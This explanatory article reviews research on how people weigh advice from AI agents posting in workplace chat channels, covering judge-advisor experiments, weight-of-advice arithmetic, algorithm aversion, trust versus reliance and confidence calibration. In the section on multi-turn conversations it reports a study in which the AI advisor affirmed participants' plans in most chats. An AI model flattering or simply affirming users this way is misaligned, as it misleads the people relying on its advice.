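# How people weigh advice from AI agents posting in shared workplace channels

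## What is a judge-advisor experiment, and how does it apply to AI agents in workplace channels?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can read and post messages in a workplace channel and can often take other actions, such as changing code. Companies now place these agents in the chat rooms, forums and comment threads their staff already use. When an agent answers a question there, its answer is advice, and a person still decides whether to act on it, for example by running a command, quoting a figure or moving a deadline.

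Psychologists have studied how people take advice for about three decades, largely with a laboratory procedure called the judge-advisor experiment. A person gives an estimate, sees somebody else's, and then gives a final one. Researchers measure how much weight the person gave the advice by how far the estimate moved toward it. They have since put AI systems in the advisor's place, and much of the evidence on how people weigh AI advice comes from this procedure or a similar one. A busy workplace channel differs from the laboratory in several ways, some of which affect whether researchers can take the usual measurements.

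### What agents do in channels

On 23 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Tag, which adds its AI model Claude to selected channels in the workplace chat program Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), anyone in the channel can type @Claude with a request. The agent splits the job into stages, works through them with the tools an administrator has connected, and replies in a thread. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, so one person can continue an exchange that another started. An optional "ambient" setting lets the agent post without a request, which Fortune (2026) described as a way to keep employees updated and follow up on forgotten threads.

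Slack Code followed on 20 August 2026. In its announcement, Slack (2026) distinguished questions, which an agent can answer in a thread, from tasks too big for a single reply, which get their own channels. Someone tags a coding agent in an ordinary conversation, and the agent opens a new channel for the job. According to Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, everyone there can read the exchange, look over the changed code and approve the work before it ships. Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, reported a demonstration in which someone mentioned a broken feature in an engineering channel. An agent named Devin marked the message with an emoji, replied in the thread, investigated, and opened a proposed code change, tagging the engineer who owned that code. Coding gets most of the publicity, but answering questions is more relevant to advice, and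 Hernandez (2026), in *Slack Code*, lists "answering questions in threads" first among the things agents already do in Slack.

A machine-written answer can reach a reader by four routes, which differ in who asked for it and whose name is on it. In the simplest, a colleague tags the agent and it replies under its own name. Only that colleague asked, so everyone else who sees the reply gets advice they didn't request, on a question they may not have thought about. When an agent posts unprompted, as Claude does in ambient mode, nobody has asked for the advice.

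An agent that holds someone's login or permissions can also post through that person's account. The message then carries the name of a colleague who may never have read it. Finally, a colleague can consult an AI in private and paste its text into the channel, which makes it a relayed AI answer. The colleague has at least seen the text but may not have checked it. In both cases, the reader's source attribution (their belief about who or what wrote the message) can easily be wrong.

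### The procedure and its measure

The psychologists Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor system in 1995. The "judge" is the person who must give the answer. The "advisor" supplies an opinion and has no say in the decision. A typical round has three steps:

1. The judge reads a question with a numerical answer and writes down a first estimate, often with a rating of confidence.
2. The judge sees the advisor's estimate.
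3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may repeat the first one, copy the advice or be any other number.

*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) shows how such an experiment works. In its first experiment, 197 students sat at separate computers, estimated 20 airline distances between European capitals, and rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 7. Students in two of the three groups then saw an earlier participant's estimate before estimating again. The third group also estimated each distance twice but saw no advice, which let the researchers separate the effect of advice from the effect of practice. Across three experiments, participants who received advice also got better at the task itself, particularly when the advice was good. If a team reads the same agent every day, part of the agent's influence will therefore already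 be in each person's "first" estimate, where the standard measure can't detect it.

The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an engineer expects a database migration to take 40 hours. An agent in the channel estimates 80, and the engineer settles on 70. The engineer has moved 30 of the 40 hours between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. Staying at 40 would have given 0, settling on 60 would have given 0.5, and moving to 80 would have given 1. The value can also fall outside that range. A final estimate of 30 gives −0.25, because the engineer moved away from the advice, and a final estimate of 90 gives 1.25.

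The formula does not include how long the migration actually took. Weight of advice measures reliance, which is what people do with advice, while trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and stresses how easily trust and reliance diverge. People can report high trust in a system that merely tends to agree with them, and they can rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

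### How much weight would be right

To call 0.75 too much or too little, one needs to know how accurate the two parties are. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the benchmark under two assumptions: the errors are unbiased, so that neither party tends to guess too high or too low, and they are independent of each other. Write w for the weight on the advice. The final estimate is then (1 − w) × first + w × advice, and its error variance, the average squared miss, is

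(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × advisor error variance.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor error variance)

The less accurate a person's own estimates are, the more weight advice deserves. In an example from Bednarik and Schultze, the judge's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, so the best weight on the advice is 75%. The engineer's weight of 0.75 would therefore be right if the agent's error variance were a third of the engineer's.

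Suppose the engineer's errors have a standard deviation of 20 hours and the agent's have one of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the agent's estimate is 400/500 = 0.8, and 0.75 is slightly too low. This raises the standard deviation of the final error only from 8.9 hours to 9.0. If the agent's errors also have a standard deviation of 20 hours, the best weight is 0.5, and 0.75 is too high. The standard deviation of the final error is then 15.8 hours, compared with 14.1 at the best weight and 20 for the engineer working alone.

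For numerical advice, over-reliance means giving the advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less. The same habit can be over-reliance with one agent and under-reliance with a more accurate one. The right weight is the one that works best on average over many estimates, so a person who uses it will sometimes still move most of the way to a bad number.

Both assumptions seem doubtful in a channel. Anthropic says that Claude builds up context by following the conversation around it, so it may well have read the engineer's guess, or the same outdated planning document that the engineer read. Their errors would then be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 in the example where the agent is the better estimator, the best weight on the agent's estimate rises to 1, because the engineer's guess no longer improves the estimate, and the final error is 10 hours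 instead of 8.9.

Nobody in a channel knows the variances. Bednarik and Schultze worked out what happens when judges misjudge the ratio between them. An engineer who overrates their own relative accuracy threefold would give the better agent a weight of about 0.57 instead of 0.8. The resulting error would be 10.3 hours, slightly less than the 11.2 hours from simple averaging. Simple averaging is more accurate when the difference in ability is small or hard to detect.

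### People favour their own estimate

In experiments, people usually move well short of halfway from their own estimate toward the advisor's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Psychologists call this pattern egocentric discounting. One common explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the advisor's. If that is right, people may discount an agent's advice less when it comes with three paragraphs of justification than they discount a bare number in a laboratory.

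Favouring one's own view does little harm when the advisor is equally good, but considerably more when the advisor is much better. If the person and the agent each have an error of 20 hours, giving the advice a weight of 0.39 produces an error of 14.5 hours, close to the best possible 14.1. If the agent's error is only 10 hours, the same weight produces an error of 12.8 hours, when the best possible is 8.9.

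The 0.39 is also an average over quite different situations. Bailey and colleagues found weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. When they analyzed several predictors together, only this description predicted the weight. The judges' age, gender and culture made no difference. They conclude that perceived accuracy matters and real accuracy doesn't, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker, because they could code the advice's real accuracy for only 35% of their results and left it out of the combined analysis. The kind of question also mattered, at least for advisors with a neutral description. People moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one definite answer and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones. Many office questions, such as how long a migration will take, are uncertain.

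### What the measure misses

Weight of advice can take extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the engineer says 40, the agent says 42 and the engineer ends at 45, the weight is 2.5. If the engineer ends at 38, it is −1. A few such rounds can distort an average, so researchers usually discard rounds where the gap is small, then raise any remaining negative values to 0 and lower any above 1 to 1. Bailey and colleagues point out that this gives a person who moved away from the advice the same score as one who ignored it, which pushes averages upwards.

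The way researchers summarise the weights can matter more than the cut-off they choose. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a forecasting game with preset advice, presented as coming from a workplace AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Averaging the weights person by person gave 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, and varying the cut-offs barely changed these figures. Fitting one weight to all rounds at once gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which moved the workplace AI from lowest to highest. This pooled method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's first forecast. Two studies reporting weights of 0.4 and 0.6 may therefore differ only in how they summarised their data. The results don't show that the label affected the weights, as Liu and Sinchaisri acknowledge, because each source came with different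 tasks in a fixed order.

In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to or very far from their first estimate. The distances an experimenter chooses between the advice and the first estimates therefore partly determine the result.

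When the advice matches the first estimate exactly, the formula divides by zero, but the agreement can still have an effect. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, which is about advice and overconfidence, argues that researchers should track how sure people are as well as their best guess. An engineer who privately thought "40 hours, maybe" and then reads the agent's "40 hours" may promise the date to a customer, even though the estimate hasn't changed.

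For channels, the most important weakness is that an average weight can hide all-or-nothing choices. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) shows that weights typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. In earlier experiments that Bednarik and Schultze summarise, people either kept their own number or took the adviser's in close to half of all cases. An average of 0.4 could therefore come from ten engineers who each moved 40% of the way to the agent's answer, or from six who ignored it and four who copied it. A badly wrong answer would somewhat distort all ten plans in the first case but ruin four in the second.

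Himmelstein and Budescu also reanalysed a well-known set of experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The difference came from the all-or-nothing stage, where people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's number outright, and not from people who averaged the advice with their own estimate.

### Scoring answers that are right or wrong

Many questions in a channel have no halfway answer, such as whether a command deletes the backup. For these questions, researchers keep the three steps but change the scoring. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. The method has also been used with professionals. In *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026) modelled the choices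 of sonar analysts who sorted images into mines and non-mines with help from two human advisors and an AI.

The informative cases are those where the person and the AI initially disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and there are four possible outcomes. The names below follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), except that "under-reliance" replaces its term "incorrect self-reliance". The counts are invented, for a person who answers 100 questions and initially disagrees with the AI on 40.

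| First answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance | 6 |

The simplest score is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Here it is 26 out of 40, or 65%. On its own it is a poor measure of judgement, because a person could also score 65% by switching in all 25 cases where the AI was right and one where it was wrong, or in all 15 where it was wrong and only 11 where it was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore adds two fractions. Relative AI reliance is the share of the AI's correct answers that the person accepted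 after a wrong start, here 20 of 25, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person resisted after a right start, here 9 of 15, or 60%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports over-reliance, the share of wrong answers accepted (6 of 15, or 40%), and under-reliance, the share of correct answers rejected (5 of 25, or 20%).

The two agreed from the start on the remaining 60 questions. Suppose both were wrong on 10 of them and the person kept the shared answer. The older, broader way of counting, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes these 10 as over-reliance because the person followed wrong advice. The rate then becomes 16 in 25, or 64%, instead of 40% for the same behavior. Ten of the 22 studies in their review used the broader count and ten used one based on disagreement, so comparing over-reliance rates across papers requires some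 care.

### What a channel changes

All these scores except the broad one need a first answer, but in a channel there often isn't one, because readers typically see the question and the agent's reply together. Without a first estimate, weight of advice can't be calculated, and nobody can tell whether the agent persuaded a reader or the reader already agreed. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice, and only four included a design that showed the question and advice together, which better matches a channel.

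The missing first estimate probably changes behaviour as well as measurement. An engineer who has committed to 40 hours can compare that with the agent's estimate of 80. A reader who never guessed has no number of their own to favour, so they may discount the agent's advice less or not at all, and 0.39 may underestimate the agent's influence in a channel. The experiments above don't test this inference, but it is consistent with a safeguard some researchers have tried, which is to make people answer before they see advice. The channel member most like the laboratory judge is someone who formed a view before tagging the agent.

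When one person asks an agent a question in a shared channel, everyone else can see the answer without any effort, including people who would never have consulted the agent. Even a small effort can keep people from getting advice. In one part of their game, Liu and Sinchaisri made people type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. People obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 25% when it had ten, though some of the ten-character rounds also had a tighter limit of eight seconds. Across all the rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice. The older literature offers little evidence on this, since fewer than 5% of the studies that Bailey and colleagues combined looked at whether advice was optional.

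The more people read a wrong answer, the more likely it is that at least one of them will act on it. Suppose each of twelve readers has a one-in-five chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. A rate of over-reliance that seems tolerable for one person using an AI is therefore much more worrying when a whole team reads the same message. But a larger audience also makes it more likely that somebody notices the error and points it out. Nuñez reports that Slack's executives make this argument for working in the open, and it is reasonable, provided that a reader who knows better sees the message in time and replies.

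In a workplace thread, nobody is assigned the judge's role. Judges in the laboratory know that the decision is theirs, and some experiments pay them for accuracy. In a thread, the person who asked may assume that an expert would have objected by now, while the expert may assume that the person who asked will test the answer before using it. Salesforce describes a check for high-stakes steps such as pushing code to production, in which the agent packages its work for an expert to sign off. Ordinary answers in a thread don't go through this check, even though a reader can act on one by hand with equally large consequences, as an incident on an internal forum at Meta showed. The company's records may not show who relied on an answer, either. The log that Anthropic offers administrators covers what Claude did and who requested it, which leaves out colleagues who followed an answer someone else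 requested.

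## Do people weigh the same advice differently when told it comes from an AI?

When an agent posts under its own name, readers know that a machine wrote the answer. Well before language models existed, psychologists studied whether knowing this changes how people use advice, with statistical formulas as the advisors. Their two best-known findings seemed to contradict each other. In one set of experiments, people abandoned a formula that forecast better than they did. In another, people gave a number more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

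### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. In a practice stage, some participants saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw only their own, and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

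The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, and this was generally true even of those who had seen it outperform the human forecaster. The model missed a student's true percentile by about 23 points on average, and seeing those errors lowered participants' confidence in it. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

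Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants who had not yet seen the model make a mistake were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Other writers have since used the term for a general dislike of machine advice, which the experiments did not find.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the judge-advisor procedure in *Algorithm appreciation*. Everyone working on a given question received the same number as advice, but some read that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. In most of the experiments, the number was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so both descriptions were true. The table gives the average weight of advice under each description.

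| Task | Advice described as human | Advice described as algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive one stranger would find another | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with a single person as the human source | 0.35 | 0.50 |

This tendency to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people is called algorithm appreciation. When 119 researchers tried to predict the result of the attraction task, on average they expected the opposite.

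People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had used 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people, chosen at random. By the best-weight formula, an average of 314 equally good estimates should get a weight of 314/315, or nearly 1, and one person's estimate should get 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they underweighted both, but the algorithm by more.

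### What reconciles the two findings

The biggest difference is whether people have seen the machine fail. Logg and colleagues' participants got no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, like the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no forecasts. In a workplace channel, a new employee has no record to go on, while a colleague may remember the wrong command that the agent recommended last week. Because everyone can read the thread, one public correction could show a dozen people that the agent makes mistakes. However, Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after each of 10 or 15 forecasts, and many workplace answers are never checked that way. Aversion may therefore be more uneven in an office, depending on who saw which mistake.

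People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In four of Dietvorst and colleagues' five experiments, the alternative to the model was the participant's own forecast, which people tend to overrate. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on the model rather than on another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. That can't explain all of it, because in Dietvorst and colleagues' last experiment the choice was between the model and another participant, and seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it.

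The human advisors in both sets of experiments were anonymous strangers. In a channel, the alternative to the agent is often a named colleague, perhaps the person who wrote the code in question, and neither set of experiments tested that comparison. Readers in a channel may also be experts. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who discounted advice heavily whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who had listened to it. An engineer who knows a system well may discount an agent's answers in the same way, and so miss correct answers as well as avoid wrong ones.

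The effect of task type is less clear. Earlier studies had found that people prefer their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, which suggests that they give algorithms less weight on matters of taste. But the attraction task was also highly subjective, and people still gave more weight to the algorithm's advice. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people's response depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task needs to take account of them as individuals.

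People favoured the AI when they saw it as more capable and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). They favoured humans in all other cases (d = −0.50). The statistic d is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. This pattern suggests that people will be more receptive to an agent explaining an error code than to one giving advice on handling a difficult manager.

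The same meta-analysis found that appreciation was stronger for attitudes than for behaviour. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of a second meta-analysis, reports that people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred a human's, while people who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. In a thread, the person who asked usually has a decision to make and most other readers don't, at least at first. If the pattern carries over to workplace channels, approving emoji under an agent's answer overstate how willing the colleagues who posted them would be to act on it.

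### When the other advisor is also an AI

An employee who reads the company agent's answer may also have a personal AI assistant open. Liu and Sinchaisri recreated this situation in two rounds of their forecasting game. Participants, playing city managers, made a first forecast and then saw recommendations from both the city's own AI system and an outside personal AI.

Liu and Sinchaisri then calculated which three weights, adding up to 1, best reproduced the final forecasts: 0.35 for the participant's first forecast, 0.37 for the company AI's forecast and 0.28 for the personal AI's. With these weights, a participant who started at 400 and then saw 500 from the company AI and 600 from the personal AI would finish at 0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 500 + 0.28 × 600 = 493.

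The company AI's lead over the personal AI is too uncertain to mean much, since the interval that Liu and Sinchaisri report for the personal AI's relative influence translates into a weight anywhere from 0.18 to 0.38. By the same method, participants' first forecasts had a weight of 0.35 both when they saw the two AIs' recommendations and when they saw only the company AI's. The personal AI's weight therefore seems to have come from the company AI's share and not from the participants' own. Because the game's tasks came in a fixed order, this is only a hint that people may reserve a certain amount of weight for their own judgment and divide the rest among however many advisors they have.

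That reserved third limits what a company could do about a personal assistant's mistakes. In some later rounds, the researchers set the company AI's number exactly as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side, so a plain average of the two would have been perfect. Participants still missed by 24.9 on average, partly because their own first forecasts kept some of the error in. They missed by 30.3 when the company AI's advice was unadjusted, but the difference of 5.5 could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5).

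The tactic has a worse problem in a shared channel, where everyone reads the same post but only some will have asked their own personal AI. Those who haven't see only the company AI's number, which is deliberately wrong. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, even an advisor that adjusts its number optimally can't remove all the error when only some people consult a personal AI. If the personal AI has the influence measured in the game, the remaining error is largest when about 58% of people consult it, and it disappears when everybody or nobody does.

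### Judging the source and processing the content

Agents in channels usually post reasons along with an answer, so readers can judge both how much they like or trust the source and whether the argument is good. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, tested whether these two judgments diverge.

In the first experiment, 196 people read about two difficult legal cases, one concerning parole and the other an insanity plea. They rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it, and rated their support again. The arguments were worded the same whether they were attributed to a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor".

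The arguments shifted participants' opinions in both cases. In the parole case, support rose by 5.1 points after an argument in favour and fell by 8.9 after one against. In the insanity case, it rose by 8.8 and fell by 7.3. Aydin and Malle found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the human. But participants approved of the AI less, giving it 54 points to the human's 62 in the parole case (a gap that just missed statistical significance) and 49 to 59 in the insanity case. Participants' approval of the advisor was almost unrelated to how far their opinions moved, with correlations of −0.12 and 0.05.

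In a second experiment, 211 people each read about one case and heard from both advisors, who took opposite sides. This made it easier for anyone with reservations about AI to side with the human. Both advisors still moved opinion by similar amounts, even though approval in the insanity case was 69 for the human and 45 for the AI. The shifts were small in both experiments, so they could have missed a modest effect of the label. Aydin and Malle's statistical check favoured equal persuasion in three of the four comparisons, but was inconclusive for the insanity case in the first experiment.

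Logg and colleagues did find a clear effect when they changed only the stated source. Their participants saw only a number, so the source was their main clue to how good it was, whereas Aydin and Malle's participants had reasons to read. The most likely explanation is that a stated source matters most when readers can't assess the content for themselves, although the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. If so, the agent's name in a channel would make little difference to an engineer who can follow the explanation, but more to a salesperson who can't.

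A label can still affect how people rate a full text. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers rated the same AI-written advice higher in quality when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label (d = 0.47). Aydin and Malle's results are a reason not to assume that people's behaviour follows their ratings. Finding out whether labels work as a safeguard requires testing what people do with wrong answers.

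### A live conversation with a person or an AI

Keeping the text fixed isolates the effect of the stated source, but it removes the differences between how people and AIs write, which readers meet in practice. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) addressed this by varying the real author and the stated author of relationship advice separately. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead let the advisors talk freely.

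The final sample was 572 people, including about 150 who served as the human advisors. The others each had a real chance of winning £97 in a lottery and had to decide how to split the prize, if they won, between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Before deciding, 144 of them discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and 150 did so with another participant. The rest decided alone. People with an advisor also named a provisional split before the chat.

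Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisors (5.64 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.92). They also found it more rational (d = 0.98) and its advice more convincing (d = 0.91). But they gave an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The evidence that the AI had no effect is modest. The data favour "no difference" between the AI and a human advisor by about five to one. The ratio is only 2.4 to one when comparing the AI with no advice, and those results are compatible with a true reduction of as much as £10.

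The chat logs suggest why people trusted the AI much more than the human advisors but were influenced by it only a little more. Both recommended nearly the same thing. When they named a figure, it averaged £36.7 for the AI and £35.9 for the humans. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, however, it adapted to the person and affirmed what they were doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors. People have no reason to change a plan that their advisor endorses, however trustworthy the advisor seems. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore an AI they trust, and advice that disagreed with them would have tested this much better.

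The experiment also can't show whether anyone relied on the advice too much or too little, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. It also can't show that the word "AI" caused the trust ratings. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors, and more often supplied facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions, so participants may have been rewarding effort.

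Only 64% of the people advised by a human believed it, even though the researchers had promised everyone that there was no deception. Everyone in the AI group knew their advisor was an AI. When Maier and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who believed their advisor was human, donations still didn't differ between the groups, and people still found the AI more trustworthy. If a third of people can doubt that their advisor is human after an explicit assurance, readers are unlikely to be much better at guessing who wrote an unlabelled message at work.

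### Why stated trust and reliance come apart

Participants trusted the AI more than a person in Maier and colleagues' study and less in Aydin and Malle's, but in both studies they behaved much the same with either source. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI systems even though they described them as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up. They trusted human experts but relied on them less. The study's explanation is that trust depended on how knowledgeable the source seemed, while reliance depended more on how easy the source was to approach. An agent that answers in a channel at any hour, without making anyone feel foolish for asking, is also easy to approach.

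Some of the gap comes from how trust is measured. A trust rating records one broad impression of a system, as Raees and Papangelis point out, so it can't be expected to predict which of twenty answers a person will follow. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's trust ratings and how often they followed the AI was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Distrust can also lead people to check an answer and then accept it. One participant in that study reported, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A staff survey showing low trust in a company's agent is therefore weak evidence that staff aren't acting on its answers.

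The distinction between source and content explains part of what remains. If trust depends mostly on the source and reliance mostly on the content, then changing the stated source should change trust but not reliance, which is what Aydin and Malle saw. But a strict version of this distinction implies that trust and reliance are uncorrelated, and the reported correlation is 0.425.

Two studies together suggest that calling an advisor an AI mainly reduces a kind of trust that has little to do with whether people follow its advice. In their second experiment, Aydin and Malle measured trust in the advisor's performance separately from trust in its morals, meaning its honesty and good intentions. Participants trusted the AI slightly less than the human on performance (3.14 vs. 3.47) but much less on morals (2.54 vs. 3.48). *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) compared four versions of a conversational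 AI that differed in warmth and in how much they used the participant's own context. In every version, 38–44% of participants switched from approving to rejecting after the conversation, and of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. That link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21), and the two studies used very different tasks, so the idea needs a direct test.

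Maier and colleagues' trust scale mixed qualities that affect reliance with qualities that don't. Its four items asked whether the advisor was competent, honest, loyal to the participant and consistent in giving its best answer. The second kind could therefore account for much of a high score. But participants also rated the AI as far more rational, which is close to competence. The near-identical recommendations therefore remain the better explanation for the near-identical donations.

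People can also accept an AI's advice because they agree with it rather than because they trust the AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An engineer who hopes a migration is safe to run may go ahead after reading an agent's post confirming it, without having formed any opinion of the agent.

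## How do expressed confidence and polished writing change the weight people give?

A salesperson who reads an agent's explanation of a database error may have no idea whether it is right, but can easily tell that it sounds sure. Readers who can't judge an answer's content look for other signs of quality, such as the stated source, a percentage, a hedge like "I think", a flat assertion, or three tidy paragraphs of reasons. A confidence cue is any sign of how certain a message sounds. These cues are useful only if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, and with AI systems the difference is often small.

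### When confidence is worth following

*Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System* (Sniezek and Van Swol, 2001) found that decision-makers trusted confident human advisors more and were more inclined to take their advice. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for treating confidence as a sign that an advisor knows the answer. This is a reasonable shortcut among colleagues, because an engineer who says "it's definitely the cache" has often seen the problem before and will probably be criticized if wrong.

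Confidence is a useful shortcut for judging advice only if confident advice is more often right. Suppose an agent answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and writes without hedging in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its unhedged answers then include 72 right and 12 wrong, so 86% of them are right. Only 8 of its 16 hedged answers are right, so a reader would do well to check those first. But if the agent also writes without hedging in 90% of its wrong answers, hedged and unhedged answers are both right 80% of the time, and a reader can't learn anything from the tone. Likewise, a confident numerical estimate deserves more weight only if confident estimates have smaller errors.

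Even among people, confidence is often only weakly linked to accuracy, and advisors who want others to follow them sometimes exaggerate how confident they are. People who aren't told the right answers can still partly learn whose confidence to believe by comparing the advice with opinions they already hold firmly. This method misleads them when they and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes.

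### Does an AI's stated confidence match its accuracy?

Calibration error measures how far an agent's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. If an agent gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, its calibration error on those answers is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. To score a larger set, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group. If the agent also gives ten answers at 60% confidence and gets six right, the gap in that group is zero and the overall calibration error is 0.10.

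An agent that is right 70% of the time and says it is "70% sure" of every answer has zero calibration error, but its percentages don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compares four models' stated confidence with an internal score on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The internal score is the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option while answering. To measure stated confidence, the researchers then showed each model its own answer and had it rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

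| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, internal (corrected) | Calibration error, internal (uncorrected) | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

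Stated confidence had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for the corrected internal scores. Most of that difference comes from the correction, so it is weak evidence that the models misreport their own reliability. Kumaran and colleagues had rescaled the internal scores using another 1,000 questions with known answers. Without the rescaling, the internal scores were worse calibrated than stated confidence in three of the four models. When the researchers corrected stated confidence in a similar way, its calibration errors fell to about 0.03 or less. A company could in principle do the same for its own agent, but it would need many marked answers to the kind of question its staff ask.

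Rescaling can't improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it doesn't change how the answers rank. Given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, the stated confidence would point to the right one only about 55% of the time, compared with 75% for the internal score, so a reader who sees only the stated confidence has very little to go on.

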